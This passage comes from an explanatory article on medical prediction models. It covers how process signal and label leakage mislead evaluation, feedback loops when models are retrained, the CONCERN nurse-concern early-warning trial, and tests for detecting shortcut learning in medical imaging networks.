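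Calibration doesn't solve the problem either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model's probabilities are correct both before and after doctors start using it, the model has made no difference to outcomes. If the probabilities were correct before, the predicted probability *f*(*x*) equals the outcome rate in group *x* under the old treatment policy. If they are still correct afterwards, *f*(*x*) also equals the rate under the new policy, so the two rates are equal. In a group whose treatment changed, one of these is the rate with treatment and the other is the rate without it, so the treatment had no effect on that group.

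The toy hospital fits the theorem. Its model gives flagged patients a 47% risk of death, and that figure can stay correct only if the drug has no effect. A leaking model's late alerts also fit, because they can stay well calibrated indefinitely.

The theorem is less decisive for real models, which have many inputs. A new treatment could save some patients and harm others with the same predicted risk, leaving their average outcome unchanged. Other changes can also hide an effect, such as sicker patients arriving just as treatment improves. Doctors also usually treat some patients but not others already, often for reasons related to the model's inputs, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave that case to later work.

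For these reasons, their table is better as a warning than as a monitoring tool. They recommend it only for checking, after the fact, a model that a hospital introduced without a proper trial. The table shows that a hospital can't treat a falling AUC as proof of failure or a steady one as proof of safety, so somebody also has to find out what happened to the patients.

### Retraining on the altered outcomes

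Developers often retrain a model on recent data when its performance drops, which can make the problem worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. ECMO is scarce and risky, so the hospital in the example doesn't offer it to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%.

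A model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Because of this prediction, doctors withhold ECMO, and the patient dies. The same happens to similar patients over the next five years. When developers retrain the model on data from those years, its prediction for such patients falls to 0%. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital can't tell from its data because none of these patients received the treatment.

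Relying on a model can also change the kind of signal a cue carries, as in this example. A past transplant affects the body, and at first its link with death may have been largely biological. After five years of refusals, part of the link comes from the hospital withholding ECMO from transplant patients. That part is process signal, and the retrained model can't separate it from the rest.

Balcarcel and colleagues also describe the opposite loop. A model warns that a patient with sepsis will develop low blood pressure within six hours, the team gives fluids and hydrocortisone, and the blood pressure does not fall. The warning then looks like a false alarm in the records. If this happens often, clinicians may lose trust in a model that is helping them.

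Retraining is risky here too. At the toy hospital, a model retrained after the first year of the new drug would predict a 24% risk for flagged patients, which is correct for patients who receive the drug. If the hospital gives the drug only to patients with a predicted risk above 30%, it would stop treating the flagged patients, and 80 of them would die the next year instead of 40.

One remedy is to predict the outcome under a stated treatment, such as the chance of survival with ECMO and the chance without it. Developers need data from randomised trials to do this well. With ordinary records, they must assume that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, which is often doubtful. A simpler step is to record how often clinicians follow a model's advice. If they usually follow it and the model appears to overestimate risk, the treatment may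 be working.

The ECMO and blood-pressure cases are hypothetical, and van Amsterdam and colleagues used only simulated data. The mechanism is hard to dispute, but neither paper measures how often it harms patients.

### CONCERN, a warning system built on nurses' worry

The usual complaint about process signal is that it only tells clinicians what they already suspect. CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses), an early-warning system for hospital patients, was designed to do almost that, but the suspicion comes from nurses and the warning also goes to doctors.

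Nurses often notice that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs change much. The patient may look paler or seem slightly confused. A worried nurse checks the patient more often and adds comments to the record, but colleagues rarely read those comments. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of the model that uses these checks and comments to make predictions.

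Most of its inputs are counts of what nurses did over the previous 12 hours:

- how often they recorded heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature and blood oxygen, and how often they added a comment to each
- how often they took all five measurements together, or only one
- how often they gave a medicine prescribed "as needed", withheld a scheduled one or wrote a note

The model counts each of these separately for usual and unusual times of day. It also uses the date, the hour and 21 topics from nurses' notes, such as chest pain, abnormal mental state or general concern.

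The counts ignore the measured values, so a heart rate of 60 and one of 160 each add one to the total. The counts can still be informative because of how nurses work. If a patient's oxygen level keeps dropping, a nurse may repeatedly turn up the supply to keep the reading normal, and add a comment each time to alert the doctor. Only the comments then show that the patient needs more and more oxygen.

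CONCERN is therefore mostly a process-signal model, but not purely, because nurses' notes also record facts about the patient, such as chest pain.

Rossetti and colleagues used past records to compare CONCERN with MEWS and NEWS, two widely used scores based on vital signs. A high CONCERN score was about as informative about an event 48 hours later as a high MEWS or NEWS score was about an event 6 hours later. The often-repeated claim that CONCERN gives warning 42 hours earlier comes from this result. But the comparison is of how strongly the scores are associated with later events, so it doesn't mean that each patient's alarm comes 42 hours sooner.

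A separate study, *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the number of observations and their values complement each other. It used 63,285 intensive-care admissions across the United States to predict death or cardiac arrest at least 12 hours ahead. The frequency of nurses' observations and MEWS each gave an AUC of 0.67 alone, and combining them raised it to 0.71. The models were simple and their scores modest, and the data lacked the time of day, which CONCERN uses.

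### The CONCERN trial

Good predictions on past records can't show whether patients benefit, so the team ran a randomised trial. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which included 74 hospital units in two health systems in the northeastern United States. In 37 randomly assigned units, nurses, doctors and other prescribers saw a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name, updated hourly, and could click the icon to see the reasons for the score. The other 37 units continued care as usual. The trial ran for a year in each health system, between October 2020 and October 2022.

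The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays, 33,024 with CONCERN and 27,869 with usual care. It excluded patients in palliative care or with do-not-resuscitate orders. The hazard ratios below compare how quickly events occurred in the two groups, after adjustment for age, sex, race, other illnesses, health system and time in intensive care. A ratio below 1 means fewer events with CONCERN.

| First event in hospital | With CONCERN | Usual care | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
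|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |

The risk of death was 36% lower with CONCERN, and the risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care was 25% higher. There was no clear difference in cardiac arrests or readmissions. Patients also went home sooner, after an average of 6.6 days instead of 7.2. The paper reports this reduction as 11.2%, but both the averages and its adjusted ratio of 0.914 correspond to about 9%.

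The raw death rates slightly exaggerate the effect because, by chance, the usual-care group had 12 intensive-care units and the CONCERN group had 9, and patients in intensive care are more likely to die. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises medical research for doctors, calculates from the raw rates that CONCERN prevented one death for every 250 patients. Applying the adjusted ratio to the usual-care death rate gives roughly one for every 300, which is still a large benefit for such a simple intervention.

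The CONCERN analysis followed each patient only until the first event, so it counted a patient who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there as a transfer, not a death. Since CONCERN increased transfers, it could have removed some deaths from the count without preventing them.

Deaths after transfer to intensive care probably don't explain most of the difference in deaths. At the usual-care rates, the CONCERN group would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers. It had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers. Even if all 58 extra transferred patients had died in intensive care, more than half of the difference would remain. Total deaths, including those after a transfer, would measure the benefit better.

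The increase in transfers fits the intended mechanism, in which the icon makes doctors take a nurse's worry seriously and move the patient earlier. It also shows why the AUC is hard to interpret once people rely on a model. The developers trained CONCERN to predict deterioration, which they defined to include unplanned transfer to intensive care. If a doctor transfers a patient because of a red icon, the prediction is self-fulfilling, though the transfer may well have saved the patient's life. The trial could detect a benefit because it compared patient outcomes between randomly chosen units and did not rely on the model's accuracy.

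The trial is the best evidence so far that a model can help patients by using process signal. Like Epic's sepsis alerts, CONCERN may help by passing one clinician's suspicion on to others. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* quotes Rossetti as saying that the system would not work without nurses' decisions and expertise.

The trial doesn't show that process signal is better than biological signal, or even that the counts were responsible for the benefit. The hospitals introduced a package that included staff training, posters and a well-designed display, and no group of units received the same package with a score based on vital signs instead. Wan and colleagues, who include Rossetti, also note that the training and display may have contributed to the success.

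### Whether the signal lasts

CONCERN depends on nurses charting more when they are worried, and the system could change how they chart. The developers expected this, so their protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021), included an initial phase for studying how staff adapted to the score, followed by updated versions of the model.

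The trial team ended up not needing to update the model. According to the supplement to Rossetti (2025), *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, the team checked the model's performance in the first health system before the second one started, and used the same version throughout. This is encouraging, but it covers a short period, and the trial's results are averages over a year, which could hide a decline towards the end.

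The system could change how nurses chart, making their charting more or less informative. A nurse who wants a doctor to come may record extra vital signs to turn the icon red. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins who was not one of the trial's authors, suggests that the system may encourage nurses to show their worry in this way, and that this could make it more effective. That could hold as long as nurses do so only when they are worried, because if they did it for every patient, the icon would no longer show which patients worried them.

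Nurses might instead relax when they see a green icon and check the patient less often, which would help to keep the icon green. A yellow icon could have the opposite effect, because a nurse who responds with extra checks adds to the counts used to calculate the next score. The extra attention is useful if the patient really is getting worse, but otherwise it would produce more false alarms that seem to confirm the first.

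Gleason also points out that charting habits differ between units and between nurses, and that busy nurses may enter measurements long after taking them. This matters for a model that relies on timing, especially because the busiest shifts can be those with the sickest patients.

Automation is a more direct threat. The trial's supplement describes a unit whose policy requires vital signs every 6 hours, where a nurse who is worried about a patient takes them every 2. Over 12 hours, that patient has 6 sets of readings instead of 2. If the hospital bought monitors that recorded vital signs every minute, the patient would have 720 sets whether or not the nurse was worried.

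The effect depends on what the hospital automates. Software that only records what a nurse has decided to do could preserve the signal, and might improve it by recording the correct time. A device or rule that sets when measurements happen would remove it. In the talk *Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI*, Rossetti (2026) similarly describes required documentation as noise and nurses' own patterns of surveillance as signal. Rossetti also warns developers in the slides not to assume that nursing data stay consistent over time or between units.

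Casey (2025), in *How AI Uses Nurses' Expertise to Detect Patient Deterioration Earlier in Hospitals*, reports that a number of adult hospitals around the United States are already introducing CONCERN and that the team is adapting it for children. If these hospitals track how often nurses chart for patients who stay well and for those who deteriorate, they should be able to see whether the difference between the two groups shrinks once CONCERN is in use.

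## Which tests can tell the three kinds apart

The hospitals introducing CONCERN know which cue to watch because its developers chose to count nurses' observations, whereas the developers of an image network usually have to run experiments to find out what it relies on. Most of the available tests show something narrower than which kind of cue a model uses, and their results are easy to overinterpret.

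### Models that see no anatomy

Researchers can run the easiest test before they train the real model. They give a simple classifier only information that should contain nothing about the disease, such as the dimensions of the image file, and check whether it can predict the label. If the data contain only biological signal, the AUC should be about 0.5. A much higher score means that the data contain process signal or label leakage, which any model that can detect it could use.

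Toufah and colleagues ran this test on six public mammography collections. All three work at Qanary, a company that develops mammography screening software, and two are inventors on a pending US patent application for checks on a model's inputs. After finding the problem in the Saudi collection, they wrote down a rule for later datasets. If file dimensions or four crude texture measures predicted the label with an AUC above 0.60, they would investigate before training anything else. They left the classifier untuned so that nobody could accuse them of tuning it to make datasets fail.

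The AUC of 0.979 for the Saudi collection came from a public copy. On the team's own copy, a different export of the same images, the dimensions gave an AUC of 1.00. One patient accounts for the difference. In the public copy, most suspicious images were 1,267 pixels wide, but this patient's four were 1,282, close to the 1,284 of some normal images. Whenever this patient was in the test data, the training data had no images of that width, so the classifier grouped the four with the normal images.

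The team then tried three ordinary repairs, none of which worked.

| Repair | What the classifier received | AUC, team's copy | AUC, public copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Dimensions | 1.00 | 0.979 |
| Resize every image to 224 by 224 pixels | Texture | 0.863 | 0.847 |
| Equalise the shorter sides, then resize | Texture | 0.930 | 0.853 |
| Keep only the small images | Dimensions and texture | 1.00 | 0.980 |

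Exporting or cropping the two groups separately would produce this pattern, but the team did not see how the files were made. If someone exported the suspicious images separately because radiologists had already graded them, the image dimensions are label leakage. If the clinic used a different machine for patients who worried the staff, the dimensions are process signal. The classifier's score would be the same in both cases.

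All 5,202 images in the Chinese collection have the same dimensions, so predicting cancer from dimensions gave an AUC of exactly 0.50. Texture gave 0.63, which was too high to pass, so the team looked more closely. The collection has two parts, and 51% of the breasts in one had cancer, compared with 98% in the other. Predicting cancer only from which part an image came from gave an AUC of 0.78. The team therefore kept only the more balanced part, which passed both planned checks, with 0.50 for dimensions and 0.58 for texture.

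They tried the patients' serial numbers only afterwards, and got the AUC of 0.9926 mentioned earlier. When the patients are sorted by serial number, the diagnoses come in long runs. Three consecutive tenths of the list contain no cancers, and the last two tenths contain almost only cancers. A network that receives only pixels has no access to the serial numbers, but it could benefit from the order if something that affects the images, such as the machine, also changed along the list. The team did not test this. They conclude that a pass "is not a certificate", because a check can only detect cues that somebody thought of.

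A failed check can mislead as well. An American collection of digitised films failed because the image dimensions gave an average AUC of 0.654 over 20 random splits. But the team chose to use that average only after seeing the results. On the official test sets for the collection's two parts, the AUCs were 0.56 and 0.59, which would both have passed. These films are also cropped to the breast, so image size may partly reflect breast size, which is a physical trait of the patient. The other three collections passed, although the team ran only one or two checks on each.

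Age raises a similar difficulty. It predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.67 in the part of the Chinese collection that the team kept. They did not count this as a failure, because cancer is more common in older patients. They treat 0.67 as a score an image model has to beat.

The Saudi result is hard to doubt because anyone with the public copy can check it. However, the scripts for the first round of tests are missing, and the team did not measure whether networks trained on these collections use the cues.

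### Matched test sets

Matching tests a finished model on cases and controls that are alike in the process cues researchers suspect. When Badgeley and colleagues did this, their hip-fracture network's AUC fell to 0.52. A process cue should stop helping the model once researchers match on it, while a biological cue should still work. Leakage usually still works too, because nobody thinks to match on it. Matching is impossible if the leak copies the label exactly, as image size did in the Saudi collection.

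A fall to 0.5 can occur even when the model detects the disease, although people usually take it to mean that the model never did. For example, using the toy hospital's numbers, suppose the condition causes a swelling that is visible on the X-ray and at the bedside. The model detects the swelling, and doctors mark the X-ray order "priority" whenever they see the swelling.

| | Swollen, priority order | Not swollen, routine order | Total |
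|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Does not have it | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Comparison patients matched on priority | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Before matching, the model's AUC is 0.85. In the matched test set, it flags 80 of the 100 sick patients and 80 of the 100 comparison patients, so its AUC is 0.50. The model was detecting an effect of the disease, but the drop in AUC makes it appear to have relied on how urgent hospital staff considered each case.

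Real doctors are less consistent. If they marked 90% of the swollen patients as priority and 10% of the others, about 37 of the 100 matched comparison patients would be swollen, compared with 10 in a random sample. The model's AUC would fall from 0.85 to about 0.71, and someone might conclude that much of its performance came from process signal.

Epidemiologists know this problem well. *Not always towards the null* explains that adjusting for a step between a cause and its effect closes the path through that step. Here, the path runs from the disease through the swelling to the model's flag. The order's priority isn't on that path, but matching on priority amounts to matching on swelling, which closes the path.

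*Methodologic considerations in the design and analysis of nested case-control studies* calls the same effect overmatching, in which matching makes the comparison patients resemble the sick ones in the feature under study. The more closely that feature is linked to the matched variable, the more its association with the outcome shrinks. But if the variable is linked to both the feature and the outcome, choosing comparison patients at random can make the association look too strong, and that error can be larger than the one from overmatching.

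A model that detects the crack in a broken bone would still work after matching, because a patient without a fracture has no crack, however urgent the order. The New York result is therefore still strong evidence that the network did not detect fractures. It is weaker evidence that the network relied only on the hospital's process, because the priority of the order was one of the matched variables and some of the lost signal may have come from bodily signs that had also worried the doctors.

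One precaution is to match in steps, as Badgeley and colleagues did, and to leave variables that respond to the disease until last. Each step also discards data. Matching shrank the New York test set from 5,970 X-rays to 411, which came from 186 patients and 6 of the 11 machines.

### Earlier and earlier cut-offs

For models that use records, researchers can repeat the evaluation with earlier and earlier cut-offs. The Michigan study of Epic's original sepsis model did this, and the AUC fell to 0.47 for predictions made before treatment. Leakage stops helping once the cut-off comes before someone enters the leaking item, and a cue based on clinicians' suspicion stops helping once the cut-off comes before the first sign of that suspicion. Biological signal should fade more gradually, because the disease is less advanced earlier on.

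Clinical suspicion begins before anybody records it. A nurse may check a patient more often for hours before a doctor orders a blood culture. A model that relies on those extra checks would still predict well from data recorded before the first order, and could be mistaken for one that had detected the disease.

Patients who never develop the disease have no onset, so researchers have to choose a cut-off for them. Using the whole stay risks repeating the fault in the Duke sepsis model, which relied on the length of the record. Pairing each of these patients with one who does develop the disease, and cutting both records at the same number of hours after admission, is safer. Scoring the same patients at every cut-off also helps. Otherwise, patients whose treatment began on arrival drop out, and their absence alone makes the test harder or easier.

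Many patients have several X-rays, so researchers could test a pneumothorax model on each patient's last X-ray before the chest drain and the first one after it. A model that detects the collapsed lung should do at least as well on the earlier X-ray, because the lung has not yet re-expanded, while a model that detects the drain should do much worse.

### Retraining with a stronger or weaker cue

These tests leave the model unchanged. Another approach is to train many versions of it and check whether their behaviour depends on the suspected cue.

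*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) does this for age in chest X-rays labelled for effusion. Each network predicts both effusion and age from shared internal features. During training, the researchers pushed those features to carry more or less information about age. They trained 125 networks, using 25 settings with 5 random starts each.

To measure how much age information each network held, they froze the network and trained a simple predictor of age on its features. The average error was 6.4 years for a network trained only to estimate age and 13.6 years for always guessing the average age, so a useful experiment has to cover most of the range between those two figures. They then measured how much each network's detection rate and false-alarm rate varied with the patient's age. If the rates vary less with age as the age information is removed,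 the networks were using it.

The researchers checked the method on the skewed data described earlier and on data in which they had removed the link between age and effusion.

| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without effusion | Correlation between age error and unevenness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Link strengthened | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
| Link removed | About zero | 0.12, not significant |

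A negative correlation means that networks with less information about age treated ages more evenly. As expected, the correlation was strongest where age was the most useful cue.

The experiment also shows that finding information in a network tells us little about how the network uses it. Among networks with about the same amount of age information (an age error between 8.5 and 9.5 years), performance varied by 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data and by 47% after training on the skewed data.

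For acne, changing the age information in the network had no clear effect on how unevenly it performed across ages. This was surprising because patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than patients with other skin conditions, the network carried a lot of age information, and it missed acne more often in older people. The researchers suggest other causes for the unevenness, such as a condition looking different in different groups. But the correlation was −0.18, close to the −0.22 that counted as evidence of shortcut learning for effusion, so it is safer to conclude that they did not detect reliance on age than that there was none.

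This test can show that a cue matters, but not where it comes from. The procedure would be the same for age, which is biological, and the make of the scanner, which would be a process cue. The researchers look for reliance on a patient's age that makes performance uneven without improving it much. The test also requires a record of the cue for every patient. It applies to a way of training networks, so a network that a hospital has bought may differ from the 125 in the experiment.

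### Editing, masking and separating cues

The most direct way to test whether a model uses a cue is to change only that cue. This is easy with text, because an experimenter can replace a single word.

In *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts*, Nataraj, Das and colleagues (2026) studied networks that outline a lesion with the help of a short caption, such as one describing a small pink polyp. For colonoscopy and breast ultrasound, a program had derived the caption's size word from the correct outline, which was later used to score the network. "Small" meant the lesion covered less than 8% of the image. This is label leakage because the correct outline doesn't exist yet when a doctor needs the network to draw one.

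The researchers first showed that the leak was present. The captions alone explained 54% to 77% of the variation in lesion size on six of seven test sets. They note that this doesn't show that a network uses the information, so they also edited the captions. On colonoscopy images and chest X-rays, keeping only the words about size or extent preserved 84% to 98% of the improvement from captions, while deleting only those words removed 52% to 77% of it. Calling the polyp a rock did not reduce performance. Finally, they retrained a network on captions without the size information, and it did not use the size words at test time. Together, these results are very strong evidence of leakage.

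Images are harder to edit. Swapping the letters on the COVID-19 X-rays worked because a letter covers only a small patch. A patient's sex or a scanner's processing can affect the whole image, so there is no obvious part to remove.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, describe a method called OSCAR for cues that people can't see. It compares three networks: the one under investigation, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected cue. For each network, the researchers make heat maps of the test images, divide them into regions and rank the regions by importance. They then calculate

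ρ = correlation(*e*_test, *e*_cue)

where each *e* is what remains of a network's ranking after subtracting the part that the balanced network's ranking predicts. A high ρ means that the tested network and the cue network favour the same regions for reasons the disease doesn't explain.

In one experiment, 9,950 of the 10,000 training X-rays showed either a woman with effusion or a man without it. The correlation between the network trained on these X-rays and the network that predicted sex was 0.90 to 0.92 for one network design and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. It fell towards zero as the researchers added more X-rays of men with effusion and women without it.

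Knowing the regions did not help much to repair the network for chest X-rays. Achara and colleagues reduced the contribution of regions linked to sex and increased that of regions linked to the disease, then measured accuracy in the worst-performing of the four patient groups. When the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces, this accuracy rose from 21% to 75% for one network design. On chest X-rays, it rose from 26% to 30% for that design and fell from 35% to 33% for the other. They suggest that the sex cue is spread across the chest, perhaps partly through the shadow of breast tissue. OSCAR also requires images that line up with each other and heat maps that reflect what the network does. Its evidence is a correlation, so it can identify suspicious regions but cannot prove that they drive the predictions.

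Instead of removing a cue from the image, developers can try to separate it inside the network. Müller and Berens compared several ways of doing so. Their networks divide the internal features into one group, *z*₁, for the disease and another, *z*₂, for the unwanted cue. Training then minimises

classification error + λ × *D*(*z*₁, *z*₂)

where *D* measures how much the two groups of features depend on each other, and λ sets how heavily that dependence counts.

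In the chest X-ray experiment, 95% of the training images showed a man with effusion or a woman without it. The researchers used three test sets: the original one, a balanced one in which sex did not predict effusion, and an inverted one in which 95% of the images had the opposite pattern.

| Training method | AUC, original | AUC, balanced | AUC, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
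| Separation by distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Adversarial training, which penalises features that reveal sex | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Repeating the rare combinations more often | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Repeating them and separating by distance correlation | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Separation by mutual information | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Distance correlation and mutual information measure dependence and are zero only when two quantities are unrelated. The simplest remedy, repeating the rare combinations, did almost as well as the best of the others. The ordinary network had the same AUC on the original and balanced test sets, so comparing those two would have suggested that sex did not matter, when in fact its effect appeared only on the inverted set.

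A network's reliance on the cue depended on how strong the cue was in the training data. Several remedies already helped with chest X-rays when 70% to 85% of the men in the training data had effusion, but with an artificial noise pattern in retinal scans, the benefit appeared only at about 90%. Müller and Berens studied one known cue at a time and warn that a network may switch to another cue when it loses the first. For example, a model that passes the inverted test for sex could still rely on the scanner.

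### Present but unused

As in the retraining experiment on age, networks in another experiment carried information without relying on it. Achara and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict patients' sex from the internal features of their chest X-ray networks. For one design, the classifier's AUC was 0.92 with the heavily skewed network and 0.91 with the balanced one, although the balanced network did far better in its worst group.

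Simple arithmetic shows how this is possible. Suppose a network's final score is

score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂

where *z*₁ reflects fluid around the lungs and *z*₂ reflects sex. If *w*₂ is zero, anyone who inspects *z*₂ can recover the patient's sex, but changing it has no effect on the score. Networks compute many such features because these help to describe images in general, and the final step can ignore most of them.

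Tools that search for shortcuts often measure only whether a signal is present. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, combine more than 20 detection methods and define a shortcut signal as information about a patient attribute that remains in the features once the label is known. They tested 12 of the methods on artificial data that contained no such signal, and three falsely detected one every time. Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated the false detections.

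On a large collection of chest X-rays, 6 to 8 of 13 methods detected sex, depending on the network. Without the three unreliable methods, 3 to 5 of the remaining 10 did. Agreement between methods makes it more certain that the information is present, but if they all measure only presence, their agreement can't show that the model uses it.

### Other sites, uniform protocols and silent trials

An outside test is most informative when researchers choose a site because its process differs in a particular way. If they suspect that a model relies on whether a scan came from a portable scanner, they need a hospital that uses portable scanners for everybody, or for different patients. To tell leakage apart from biological and process signal, they can run the model on live data without showing clinicians its predictions.

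The toy hospital's three models, which no ordinary test could tell apart, give different results when the developers combine these tests.

| Model | Archived records, hospital with the same routines | Archived records, hospital that uses the portable scanner for everyone | Silent trial at the toy hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue change | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Scanner mark | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
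| Billing code | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The silent trial exposes a model's reliance on the billing code, because nobody has entered the code when the model makes its prediction. Reliance on the scanner mark goes undetected because staff choose the scanner as they always have.

Real results are less clear, because the outside hospital may also differ in its patients, instruments or labels. Researchers should decide in advance which cue they are testing and check that the other differences are small.

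Another option is to use data from a study that imaged everyone by one protocol. Müller and Berens suggest UK Biobank and the German National Cohort for future tests. If every participant has the same scan on the same type of machine, whatever their symptoms, the scan can't reflect a doctor's suspicion. But volunteers tend to be healthier than hospital patients, so the data may include few severe cases. Process signal can also return through the labels if they come from ordinary medical records, because people who see doctors more often have more chances to be diagnosed.

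### What existing data cannot settle

All of these tests use data from patients whose clinicians did not act on the model's output (in a silent trial, the researchers ensure this), so the data can't show what will happen once clinicians rely on the model.

The toy hospital's doctors, for example, could respond to a flag by giving an effective drug or by withholding an effective treatment. The records from before the hospital used the model are the same in both cases, so no analysis of them can predict which response the doctors will choose.

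If a model relies on process signal, old records also can't show whether staff will keep producing the cue it uses. Testing that requires using the model in live care, preferably in a randomised trial like CONCERN's.

The table sets out what each test should show for a model that relies on a single kind of cue.

| Test | Biological signal | Process signal | Label leakage | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
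| Simple classifier without anatomy | AUC near 0.5 | High if the inputs reflect the process | High if the inputs contain the leak | Finds only cues someone thought of, and does not show use |
| Matched test set | Score holds | Score falls after matching on the cue | Score usually holds | Can remove real signal if doctors reacted to the same sign |
| Earlier cut-offs | Score fades gradually | Score drops at the first suspicion | Score drops before the item exists | Staff may be worried before they record anything |
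| Retraining with a stronger or weaker cue | Behaviour changes if the model uses the cue | Same | Same | Shows use, not origin, and only for recorded cues |
| Editing or masking | Prediction changes with the anatomy | Prediction changes with the trace of care | Prediction changes with the leaked item | Fails for cues spread across the image |
| Outside site with a different process | Score mostly holds | Score falls | Score may hold on archived data | Patients, instruments and labels may differ too |
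| One protocol for everyone | Score mostly holds | Score falls | Score may hold | Few severe cases, and labels may still reflect care |
| Silent trial | Score holds | Score holds | Score falls if the item is not there yet | Cannot show the effects of reliance |
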